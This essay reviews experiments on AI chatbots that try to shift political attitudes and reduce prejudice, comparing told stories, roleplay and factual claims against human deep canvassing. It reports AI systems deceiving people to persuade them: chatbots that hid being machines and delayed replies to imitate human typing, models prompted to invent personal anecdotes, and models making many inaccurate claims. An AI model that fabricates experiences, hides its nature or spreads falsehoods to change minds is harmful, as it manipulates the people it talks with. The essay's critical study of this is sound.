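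The chatbot never mentions in this conversation that it is an AI. An earlier draft, *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2024), explains that the team delayed the chatbot's replies slightly to imitate human typing. The survey asked participants how familiar they were with ChatGPT, so many probably guessed they were talking to an AI.

Immediately after the chat, participants felt 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people than the comparison group on a 100-point thermometer, depending on the statistical adjustments. Crabtree and colleagues report effects of 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations on their other measures, but these figures seem to be in questionnaire units, because the published standard errors imply that individual scores had a standard deviation above 1. Converting them gives a *d* of about 0.11 to 0.21 before adjustment, the same range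 as in the 2024 draft, and about 0.08 to 0.18 after it. The effect was largest on participants' stated willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, and smallest on their agreement with statements about transgender rights.

Dropout makes these results less certain. In the chatbot group, 12.2 percent of participants left before finishing the survey, compared with 1.5 percent of those who had no conversation. Lee's method therefore removes about 11 percent of the comparison group's finishers, or roughly 155 people. In the worst case, the chatbot made participants 2 points colder towards transgender people and less supportive of transgender rights. Only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero. The researchers regard the worst case as extreme, and their other checks supported an effect on every measure.

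A week later, 1,155 people, fewer than half of the participants, answered again. After adjustment, the effect on warmth had fallen from 3.9 points to 1.7, and the effect on willingness to act had almost disappeared. The estimated effect on attitudes to transgender rights had hardly changed, at 0.09 in both surveys, but with the smaller sample the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero or tell whether it had faded.

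The researchers also found from the transcripts that the chatbot relied most on fairness in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the participant valued. Participants warmed by about 4.8 points more when the chatbot's two main values were also their own top two than when neither matched. This suggests that matching helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants to get well-matched arguments.

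### A question, then a story

Costello, Pennycook, Willer and Rand came closer to an actual deep canvass in *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an LLM about either undocumented immigration or their smartphone preferences. The two conversations had the same structure, so the effort or novelty of chatting with an AI can't easily explain a difference between the groups.

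After the immigration conversation, prejudice was lower by *d* = 0.12 and support for pro-immigration policies was higher by 0.14. An earlier version of the abstract, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reports 1,111 participants and nearly the same effects, 0.13 and 0.15. Five weeks later, during the 2024 presidential election, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale. Costello and colleagues mention a lasting effect only for prejudice.

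They then used an LLM to help label what had happened in each conversation, and looked for the features that went with the largest changes. The best predictor, for both prejudice and policy, was a sequence of three steps:

1. The AI asked about the participant's own experience with immigration.
2. The participant acknowledged having none.
3. The AI told a concrete story about an immigrant.

Exchanges that consisted only of information did not predict change in this way.

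The sequence looks a lot like the third step of the human script. It is also relevant to Fleischer's view that voters' own memories matter most, because the participant had none to offer and the only story came from the AI. If the story caused the change, an AI that only asks questions would leave out what worked best.

But the finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign who went through the three steps. That depended partly on what each participant wrote. The researchers did randomly assign people to a topic, so they can say that the immigration conversation changed attitudes.

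One alternative explanation is that people without experience of immigration are easier to persuade. Suppose they shift by five points after any friendly conversation about immigration, while people who have immigrant friends or neighbours shift by one, because they made up their minds long ago. Because only people without experience can complete the second step, the transcripts would show larger changes where the sequence occurred, even if the story had no effect.

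Participants also influence what an AI talks about. Someone who disputes crime figures is likely to get more figures in reply, while someone who admits to knowing little about immigrants may get a story instead. The second person may have been more open to persuasion from the start. Participants who give brief, bored answers might never reach the story and might also be less likely to change their minds. Researchers who compare many features of a conversation and pick the strongest predictor will also tend to overestimate how well it predicts, because chance helps determine which feature ranks first.

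Researchers could find out how much the AI's stories contributed to persuasion by asking everyone about their experience and then randomly choosing whether the AI tells a story. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues did something similar with human canvassers, and the story persuaded people. That makes it more plausible that the AI's stories did too, but it doesn't show by how much.

Costello and colleagues call the stories concrete, but in their published summary they don't identify the immigrants or explain whether the researchers supplied real accounts or the model generated its own. An LLM with no collection of true stories to draw on would normally make up the details. They also don't state in the summary whether participants knew they were talking to an AI. The trial therefore can't count as evidence that an AI persuades people by relaying true accounts. If the model generated the stories,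 the trial shows only that such stories can accompany a change of mind, not whether telling them is honest.

### Stories that participants imagine

An AI can also make clear that a story is imaginary. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, tested this in three experiments, two in the United Kingdom and one in Kenya, with 1,358 people in total. They told participants in advance that their conversation partner was an LLM. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small one that OpenAI lets anyone download and run.

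In the roleplay version, the chatbot introduced the conversation as an imaginative exercise and asked the participant to play a refugee. It described scenes such as leaving home, waiting at a border, or being offered soup and a blanket by a volunteer, and after each one asked what the participant was thinking or feeling. The researchers instructed the model never to play the refugee itself, so the participant supplied the thoughts and feelings, and nobody claimed the events had happened.

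Bashardoust and colleagues compared this with three other chatbots. One corrected misconceptions about refugees. The second, the interview version, asked people to examine their beliefs and offered no facts. The third encouraged empathy by asking people to imagine what refugees go through, without any roleplay. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The table shows how much more each group's answers changed than the control group's, in points on a 100-point scale. An asterisk marks results the researchers count as statistically significant.

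| Chatbot | Concern and responsibility for refugees, UK | The same, Kenya | Support for refugee policies, UK | The same, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected misconceptions | 1.1 | 6.9* | 1.3 | 6.4* |
| Interview about beliefs | 2.9* | 5.5* | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Empathy | 3.6* | 5.6* | 2.5* | 5.7* |
| Roleplay | 9.7* | 12.6* | 5.7* | 6.0* |

Roleplay had the largest effect on concern for refugees in both countries, and on policy in the UK. It also took twelve rounds, while the other three took six, so the extra time may have helped. Its effect on concern remained when the researchers controlled for how long people had chatted.

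The effects were much narrower than these figures suggest. The first measure asked how worried people were about the challenges refugees face, how responsible they felt for supporting them, and how much they tried to understand people from other backgrounds. Someone who has just spent twelve rounds imagining life as a refugee could easily score higher on it without becoming less prejudiced. Another set of questions, closer to what deep canvassing researchers call prejudice, asked whether refugees take jobs, commit crime or make terrorism more likely. None of the chatbots detectably changed those answers in any of the three experiments.

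The interview chatbot is the closest of these to the approach that Fleischer's view supports. It had a small effect on concern for refugees and no detectable effect on policy support in either country. The effect on concern was not significant when the comparison group had read a factual flyer. These results are discouraging for an AI that only interviews people about their opinions. But the chatbot asked about beliefs and assumptions, not about a time when someone had helped the participant or treated them as an outsider, so the experiment didn't test the effect of asking for a personal memory.

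To see whether the changes lasted, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 554 people in the UK and surveyed 521 of them again two weeks later. The roleplay group scored 5.9 points higher than the pets group on concern and 9.6 points higher on policy. Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for having tested four chatbots. The effect may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

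No version of the chatbot told a real refugee's story, so the trial provides no evidence about perspective-getting, the strategy best supported by trials with human canvassers. It does show that an AI can engage people in an emotional story, and change some of their answers, without pretending to be human or claiming that the story is true.

In another recent trial, reported in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), 658 non-Latino white Americans talked with GPT-4o for five rounds. Depending on the group, the model presented Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as culturally separate, or it discussed technology in daily life. Participants in the two groups that heard about a shared American identity were more willing to act on immigrants' behalf, but the conversations had no significant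 direct effect on what participants did or on their beliefs about diversity. Crabtree and colleagues also found their largest immediate effect on willingness to act, and it had nearly vanished a week later, so an increase in stated willingness is weak evidence that a chatbot has changed someone's mind.

### Comparison with human canvassers

None of these trials randomly assigned people to a human or an AI canvasser, so comparing the two means comparing separate studies. The table lists the four trials that used stories or imagined scenes alongside the 2018 immigration canvass.

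| Trial | Stories | Did people know it was an AI? | Comparison group | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer-Westort and colleagues | Other people's experiences, written in advance | Yes | Control condition | Positive after adjustment, but the bounds include zero |
| Crabtree and colleagues | Simulated stories allowed, alongside moral arguments | Unclear | No conversation | *d* of about 0.08 to 0.18 after adjustment; weaker on most measures after a week |
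| Costello and colleagues | Immigrants' stories of unclear origin | Unclear | Chat about smartphones | *d* = 0.12 on prejudice, still detectable after five weeks |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, roleplay | Openly imaginary scenes | Yes | Chat about pets | *d* of 0.36 to 0.64 on concern for refugees; no detectable change in perceptions of them |
| Human immigration canvass, 2018 | Canvassers' and voters' own stories, and stories of immigrants they knew | Canvassers were human | Brief chat on another subject | *d* = 0.12 among people who talked; effects lasted about four and a half months |

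Costello and colleagues' result on prejudice exactly matches the figure for human canvassers, and it concerns the same group of immigrants. That is encouraging for AI canvassing, but Costello and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the conversation, when effects are usually largest, while Kalla and Broockman waited a week before their first survey. The AI's effect after five weeks is probably the best comparison over time. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the remaining 2.56 points would be a *d* of about 0.10, close to the human result, though the actual spread may have been different.

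The surveys also differed in how obvious their purpose was. Kalla and Broockman disguised theirs, whereas people in the chatbot trials generally answered questions about a group soon after a researcher's chatbot had discussed it with them. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Comparing them with people who had a neutral conversation about phones or pets doesn't remove this problem, because the comparison group has no reason to guess that the study is about immigrants. Waiting several weeks before the survey helps, which is another reason to give more weight to Costello and colleagues' follow-up than to the larger immediate effects in other trials.

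Participants in an online study have also already agreed to take part, whereas a canvasser has to persuade a stranger to keep the door open. If a campaign put a chatbot on its website or sent it out through a messaging app, most people would probably ignore it, so the effect per person contacted would be far smaller than in a survey. Crabtree and colleagues estimate that a conversation costs around 15 cents, so a campaign could accept a lower success rate. However, that figure mainly covers the fee for using the model, not the cost of finding people willing to chat.

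The age of the systems tested also matters. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Offer-Westort and colleagues ran their trial before adding generative models to their platform. Even gpt-oss-20b was well behind the strongest models available in late 2026. Bashardoust and colleagues expect more advanced models to have larger effects. But a more capable model would also be better at inventing a convincing mother or refugee, so greater persuasiveness would not by itself show that true stories work.

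Stories may help the effects of AI conversations last. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tested several kinds of argument, and only the narrative ones still had an effect after seven weeks. But none of the four trials in the table compared the same chatbot with and without its stories, so they can't show what an AI would lose by leaving stories out. Researchers have tested that more directly in large persuasion experiments in the UK.

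## Experiments that compare stories with facts

An AI that tells no personal stories could offer facts instead. When human canvassers kept the arguments but dropped the stories in the 2018 immigration canvass, their conversations had no detectable effect. But an LLM can produce a new statistic in every sentence, far more than a volunteer can remember. In much larger experiments, LLMs were most persuasive when they did this.

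### Eight strategies on 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participants; 42,357 different people took part. Each participant rated a policy twice on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the ratings, they talked with one of 19 LLMs that argued for the policy, except in the comparison group, which had no persuasive conversation. One of the 707 policies was cutting the country's carbon emissions to net zero by 2050, even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, not much less than the 11 minutes of the immigration canvass.

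The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts, the instructions an LLM receives before a conversation starts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and in each of the other seven they added a strategy. The table shows how each prompt changed the effect on opinion across all three experiments, and how many checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the third.

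| Strategy | What the researchers told the model to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts, studies and expert opinion, especially new ones | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Use any of the strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
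| Basic prompt | Be persuasive | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a personal story and invite the participant's | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Argue from the participant's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the participant's views, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The models shifted opinions by 8.34 points more than in the comparison group with the basic prompt, and by 10.60 points more with the information prompt. By subtraction, the shift was about 8.3 points for storytelling and about 6.8 for deep canvassing. On this measure, an AI that offers facts persuades people by about 2.3 points more than one that tells stories. The storytelling estimate has a margin of error of about half a point either way.

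Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the amount of information. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and participants said they had learned more from the conversations that persuaded people most. But the researchers varied the prompts, not the number of claims on its own, and the kind of claim must matter too. In the third experiment, the social norms prompt led to almost as many claims as the debate prompt, but it persuaded people by 0.9 points less than the basic prompt, while debate persuaded them by 1.2 points more. The storytelling conversations in that experiment also contained more claims than the basic ones without being more persuasive.

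### What the labels mean

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people find chatbots that give facts more persuasive than those that tell good stories. That is a fair summary of the scores, but two of the labels are misleading for anyone interested in deep canvassing.

In their "deep canvassing" prompt, the researchers told the model to ask open questions, repeat back what it heard, and follow up. Once it understood the participant's main view, it was to start offering evidence, facts, context or anecdotes. They did not tell it to ask about a time when someone had helped the participant, or about anyone the participant knew whom the policy affected. Anecdotes were optional, so the model did not have to tell a story either. The prompt therefore called for careful listening followed by arguments, and left out the narrative exchange, the part of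 the human method with the best evidence behind it. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues had already found that good listening did not make human canvassers more persuasive, so a poor score for this prompt is not surprising.

The format may have increased the shortfall. Participants could leave after two turns and could have at most ten. A model that spends the first few turns asking questions has fewer in which to persuade, and some participants may have left before it started. The shortfall was largest, at 3.5 points, in the third experiment, which used the most capable models. Those models gained the most from being told to use information, so holding it back may also have reduced their persuasiveness the most.

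The storytelling prompt is closer to a narrative exchange. The researchers told the model to begin with a short, emotional personal story, ask about the participant's own experiences, and work relevant facts into the narrative. The source of the story is a problem, because they described the model's strength as communicating "authentic personal experiences" but told it not to talk about itself. Instead, the story should be about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person".

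They gave the model no such person and no collection of accounts to draw on. It could take a story from its training data or make one up, but either way the recent online conversation had not happened. The model was therefore inventing an experience of its own, even though the main events of the story belonged to someone else. The consent form had warned participants that they might talk to an AI, and they would presumably find it easier to believe that an AI had chatted with someone online than that it had met someone in person.

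Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared facts with anecdotes that were probably made up, so their results don't show how persuasive a true relayed story would have been. An invented anecdote might be more persuasive than a real one because it can fit the argument perfectly, but it may also sound generic. Models allowed to make up a moving encounter did no better than models told only to be persuasive, so a designer who wants to change opinions on policy has little to gain by allowing made-up stories.

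There is also some doubt about how well the models followed their instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations and found that the models mostly used their assigned strategy. No human checked those grades, and the researchers caution against relying heavily on them.

### Facts that are not true

Offering facts is honest only if they are accurate, and the information prompt made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The table shows the results for the four models in the third experiment. Each cell gives the figure for the information prompt, then the figure for the other seven prompts combined.

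| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.9 against 2.9 | 84% against 90% | 10.4 against 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 27.8 against 9.4 | 62% against 78% | 15.4 against 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 against 8.3 | 72% against 82% | 15.5 against 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 against 13.0 | 45% against 73% | 11.8 against 9.0 |

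Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how many inaccurate claims a participant encountered. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about ten in a conversation of around nine minutes, compared with about two under the other prompts. Grok-3 made about 19. Avoiding invented personal stories therefore doesn't make an AI honest if it gets this many facts wrong.

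The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have depended on their inaccurate claims. In the second experiment, Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use fabricated information than when they gave it the ordinary information prompt. Across all the conditions, a higher number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If that is right, an AI could replace its false claims with true ones without becoming less persuasive.

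This evidence is weaker than it looks. The instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, leaving the two versions of the model almost equally inaccurate, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. An AI that dropped its false claims without replacing them might also be less persuasive. At 0.3 points per claim, making ten fewer claims would reduce the effect of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by about three points, which is most of what it gained from the information prompt. To avoid that loss, it would have to replace the false claims with true ones, and there may not be 28 good true claims on every issue.

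Telling a model to be truthful is not enough either. Another set of experiments, on elections, included explicit instructions to be truthful, but the models still spread inaccuracies, as Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025).

### An AI that may not use facts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had LLMs argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The models used facts about the candidates in the standard version. In the "no-facts" version, the researchers banned facts, evidence and all reasoned argument, and told the models to use analogies and metaphors.

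In Canada, banning facts made a difference for only one candidate, the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. The share of participants who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points after a standard conversation in his favour, and by 2.5 points after one without facts. The two versions did not differ significantly for his Liberal rival, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. But a person can warm to a candidate a good deal without switching their vote, so small differences between the versions could easily have gone undetected.

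The experiment shows how much of the effect remains when an AI has neither evidence nor anyone's experience to offer, so it does not compare facts with stories. For Poilievre, about a third remained. In one sample reply, the model compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener, but mentions nobody who has lost a job or struggled with the rent.

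A true story would have broken the rules of the no-facts version, since it is evidence about what happens to people. An AI that accurately relayed Melanie Mitchell's account of her abortion, with her permission, would give voters both a personal story and a fact. Neither research team tested such an AI.

### Whether stories last longer

Stories could still be the better choice if their effect fades more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the first experiment a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. They report this for all the strategies together, so it is unclear whether stories lasted longer than facts. It is possible to work out how much longer they would need to last. Stories would be ahead after a month if

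(share of the storytelling effect that remains) ÷ (share of the information effect that remains) > 10.60 ÷ 8.32 ≈ 1.27

If 40 percent of the information effect survived, for instance, stories would overtake it by keeping a little more than half of theirs.

A reversal of this size is plausible, because something close to one occurred in the same follow-up. Some participants had read a 200-word message from GPT-4o instead of talking with it. The conversation was about three points more persuasive immediately afterwards. A month later, the two effects were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points, so rankings taken within minutes of a conversation are a poor guide to what people will think the following month.

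Jordan Sheen's University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, provides the best-known sign that the effect of an AI's stories lasts. In the first experiment, 632 Americans gave their views on legalising the sale of kidneys. Some then wrote a paragraph about their own position. The others had a short chat with GPT-3.5, which argued for legalisation by appealing to overall benefit, individual rights or emotion, or by telling a story. Seven weeks later, only the story group's views differed significantly from their original ones.

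The differences between the groups were tiny, however. Sheen measured each effect as a group's average change divided by the spread of individual changes, which is not the same as the *d* used for the canvassing experiments. The effect was 0.22 for stories, 0.19 for overall benefit, 0.18 for emotion and 0.14 for rights. The effect for stories only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other three fell short of it, the appeal to rights by the widest margin. In a direct test, the type of argument had no detectable effect on how attitudes changed over time. At 18 weeks, the effect for stories also fell short of the threshold and was level with the effect for overall benefit.

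By the seventh week, the people who had talked to the chatbot had not changed significantly more than those who had only written a paragraph. About 450 of the original participants were left by then, too few to detect a small effect. The effects of stories may last longer, but the thesis provides very little evidence that they do.

It also didn't compare stories with facts. None of the four chatbots relied on data or studies, and Sheen describes their arguments as appeals to logical consistency. The published example of a story is plainly fiction. In it, Leila, a young woman with kidney failure in a mountain village, finds a willing seller but can't legally pay him. When the user objects that legalisation would lead to exploitation and black markets, the chatbot adds a shady dealer to the plot. When the user says people should donate kidneys instead, it refers to "voluntary donors like Leila",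 although she is the patient. A real patient's account could not change to meet each objection, so its effect might be different.

A second experiment in the thesis is relevant to Fleischer's observation that voters did not remember his story. A week after people chatted with GPT-4o, Sheen asked them to write down an argument it had made. The accuracy of their recall was unrelated to how much their attitudes had changed, though those who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more. The chatbot used arguments about political parties, not stories, but the result fits the idea that people can stay persuaded after forgetting what persuaded them.

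### Opinion, prejudice and respect

Research on human speakers is much more favourable to personal experience. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear, Schein and Gray, 2021) reports 15 studies of how people regard their political opponents. The studies included surveys, face-to-face conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and interviews on Fox News and CNN. Opponents had more respect for someone who explained a position through personal experience than through facts, although people expected facts to earn respect from the other side. Personal experience worked best when it was relevant to the issue and involved harm. Opponents then saw the speaker as more rational, since anyone can understand wanting to avoid being hurt. They also found a personal experience harder to doubt than a statistic.

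These findings are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Someone might come to respect a gun control campaigner whose brother was shot, and still oppose gun control. They might also change their mind about net zero after accepting a statistic about its cost, without respecting anyone more. Most people know little about most of the 707 policies in the UK experiments, so a new fact can easily change their answer.

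Prejudice is a judgment about people, so it is more like respect than like an opinion about carbon emissions. That may be why stories have done better in deep canvassing experiments, which usually measured attitudes to immigrants or transgender people. This explanation would also fit the correlation in Costello and colleagues' AI trial, where information alone did not predict a change of mind, and Adida, Lo and colleagues' finding that stories and corrections affect different outcomes.

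How much persuasive effect an AI loses by sticking to facts probably depends on its purpose. It seems to lose none when discussing a tax or a transport policy, at least in the short term. When the aim is to reduce prejudice, results from human canvassers suggest it could lose most of the effect. No experiment has yet assigned some people to an AI that tells true stories and others to an AI that gives accurate facts, then measured their prejudice months later. The canvassing results may also understate the effect of facts, because human canvassers offered far fewer of them than an LLM can.

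Kubin and colleagues' results also suggest a problem for an AI that tells personal stories. Listeners respect a personal experience partly because they find it hard to doubt, and they would have good reason to doubt it if they knew the speaker was a machine. An AI that relayed someone else's experience might win respect for that person, but the studies concerned people speaking for themselves.

By late 2026, newer models had replaced all the LLMs in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. GPT-3.5, which was used to tell Leila's story, was already old when the thesis appeared in 2025. Their successors' results are hard to predict. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. A more recent model might be more accurate or better at telling stories,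 and either could change the ranking.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI may be at a particular disadvantage when it uses storytelling and deep canvassing, for example because people see it as less capable of empathy. If so, a story that persuades listeners who believe it comes from a person could fail with those who know it comes from a machine. The researchers do not conclude that either method is weak in general.

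## Experiments on listeners who know the speaker is a machine

An honest AI does not let people mistake it for a person, so its stories and questions have to work on listeners who know it is a machine. To find out how much this knowledge reduces a message's effect, researchers show everyone the same text and vary only who people think wrote it, so any difference comes from that belief. These experiments don't address whether people also know that the speaker is trying to persuade them.

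Knowing that the speaker is a machine could affect the two halves of narrative exchange, telling and asking, differently.

### Stories with an AI as the stated author

Stories tend to be more persuasive when listeners are absorbed in them, and people seem to be less absorbed when they believe a machine wrote the story. Messingschlager and Appel (2022), in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, gave each of 325 German readers one of two short stories written by humans, about a couple saying a final goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Before reading, some participants were told that the author was an AI that builds new stories from the structures of existing ones, while others read a line about a human author's birth and education. Readers who thought the author was an AI were less absorbed. In a second experiment, with 489 people, the same was true of contemporary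 fiction but not of science fiction. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, put the loss of absorption at *d* = 0.45 in one experiment and 0.44 in the other.

Messingschlager and Appel attribute the loss to readers' interest in an author's life. If readers think the author may have seen or taken part in something like the events, they expect the story to be realistic and become absorbed more easily. An AI has no such life. This could also explain the result for science fiction, since no human author has lived in the future either. Readers' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to the loss.

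Those stories were openly fictional, unlike a canvasser's. Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, came closer to canvassing. They asked 985 people to write about an important moment in their own lives, then showed each of them two personal stories, one by a human and one by GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the model to write a story "from your own life", so it made up the experiences.

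The researchers ran four studies. In two of them, software chose the AI's story from an existing collection. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote a new story to match what the participant had written. In one study of each type, participants learned who had written each story before they rated their empathy with its narrator. The table shows the average ratings.

| Story | Author not stated | Author stated |
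|---|---|---|
| Human story, shown with an AI story from the stock | 4.01 | 4.10 |
| AI story from the stock | 3.83 | 3.62 |
| Human story, shown with a tailored AI story | 3.96 | 3.93 |
| Tailored AI story | 4.30 | 4.02 |

Empathy was lower when people knew that an AI was the author, by *d* = 0.27 for stories from the stock and 0.40 for tailored ones. Shen and colleagues compared separate studies and did not randomly assign people to be told who the author was, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the groups rated the human stories nearly equally, so it is unlikely that one group was simply less empathetic.

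The ratings of the human stories are the most encouraging result here for an honest AI. Software had picked those stories to suit each participant, and people who knew that a human had written them felt about as much empathy as people who knew nothing about the author. Participants gave lower ratings to stories that a machine had written, but not to human stories that a machine had selected. However, they may not have thought of the software as a speaker, and an AI canvasser that introduces and discusses a story would be much more noticeable.

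Some evidence suggests that a story is weaker when a machine tells it, even if the machine did not write it. Messingschlager and Appel cite experiments from 2017 and 2019 in which robots told stories by other authors. Listeners were less absorbed than with a human storyteller, and least absorbed with a voice assistant that had no body. The synthetic voices of the time, rather than listeners' views of machines, may have caused some of the difference.

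Participants' comments in Shen and colleagues' studies suggest why the author mattered. About 4 to 5 percent of responses mentioned authenticity when the author was unknown, and 9 to 11 percent did when the author was known. One participant felt less connected to a story that resembled their own because "I know it's not real". Another could not think of an AI's story as genuine, but wrote that "as a work of fiction I can immerse myself in it".

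People can also feel for a character they are talking to, even when they know it is imaginary. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to comfort an LLM playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. Participants reported feeling empathy, although they often failed to express it. The experiment doesn't show how much the pretence reduced their empathy, because nobody in it talked to a real person in trouble.

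Individual comments reported in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) suggest that a composite story can lose some of its force when people learn that an AI wrote it, even if it quotes real people. Participants read stories that quoted real members of a community, then learned that an AI had written them. One now saw the stories as "examples instead of real parent experiences", and another disliked an AI pretending to be human and sharing human experiences. In a comparison group, participants learned that the stories were not AI-generated, and one found them "more trustworthy, because they were written by parents".

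Other researchers have found little or no loss. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed each of 254 Americans one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic. Some participants saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's, and some saw neither. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the averages were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. These differences were not statistically significant. Participants did think the supposed human author had spent much longer on the story, typically about 148 minutes compared with six for Claude.

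The difference between the human name and Claude's is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.14. With so few people in each group, the true value could be anywhere from a slight advantage for the AI to a disadvantage of about 0.45, so the experiment doesn't clearly contradict Messingschlager and Appel. It also measured how good people thought the story was rather than how absorbed they were. Unlike Messingschlager and Appel, Todasco and Cesare found that attitudes toward AI mattered. People less positive about AI preferred to recommend a story with a human name on it, while people more positive about AI showed no such preference.

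An AI can write persuasive stories when readers judge only the text. *Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) compared stories from ChatGPT with human ones from earlier research. In three experiments, the AI's stories often absorbed and persuaded readers as much as the human ones did, and readers generally argued against the AI's stories less. But in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, Chu says that readers dislike a story they believe an AI wrote, whether or not one did.

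### Why arguments may lose less

Knowing that an AI wrote the message seems to matter less for policy messages. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was almost no difference between the AI label and no label.

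The margin of error includes a modest loss from the AI label, of up to 2.9 points compared with the human label, or nearly a third of the average effect. When the researchers left out people who didn't believe the label, the estimated loss rose to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants responded less well to the AI label. The researchers had also made persuasion easier for the AI by calling it an expert, correcting its factual errors and choosing policies on which few people had firm views.

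Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the messages stayed persuasive when labeled as AI-written because they relied on facts and logic, which tend to persuade regardless of who wrote them. They expect that the label could reduce persuasion more when an AI makes more personal, human-like appeals.

There is good reason to expect this difference. Readers can weigh an argument for importing cheaper medicines without knowing who wrote it, but a first-hand story is testimony, which listeners have reason to believe because the speaker was there. They lose that reason when they learn that an AI made the story up. If an AI relays a real person's account, listeners can still treat it as that person's testimony, provided they believe the person exists.

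*AI vs. Human Voices* (2024) reports a more direct comparison, an experiment in which participants heard either a human or an AI voice correct myths about COVID-19 vaccination. The human voice changed attitudes more, especially when the message was a narrative. Listeners finding the human more credible did not explain this narrative advantage, although the testimony explanation predicts that it would. The voices also sounded different, so people may have responded to a more expressive reading as well as to knowing that a human was speaking.

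Arguments can also be less persuasive when people think they come from a machine. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* covers research by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also covers an experiment in which Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with an LLM. The conversations reduced belief in the theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. So stories and arguments probably differ only in how much persuasiveness they lose, with stories losing more.

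### Replies to someone else's story

Canvassers have to respond when voters describe a hard time in their lives. Experiments on empathic messages test how people feel about such a response when they know it comes from a machine. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and then read a reply. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told some participants that theirs came from another person. Those participants found the reply more empathic than the others did.

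In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated this experiment with a newer model and found a slightly larger loss of empathy. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found smaller losses or none when people read advice to someone facing a break-up. The table compares the results.

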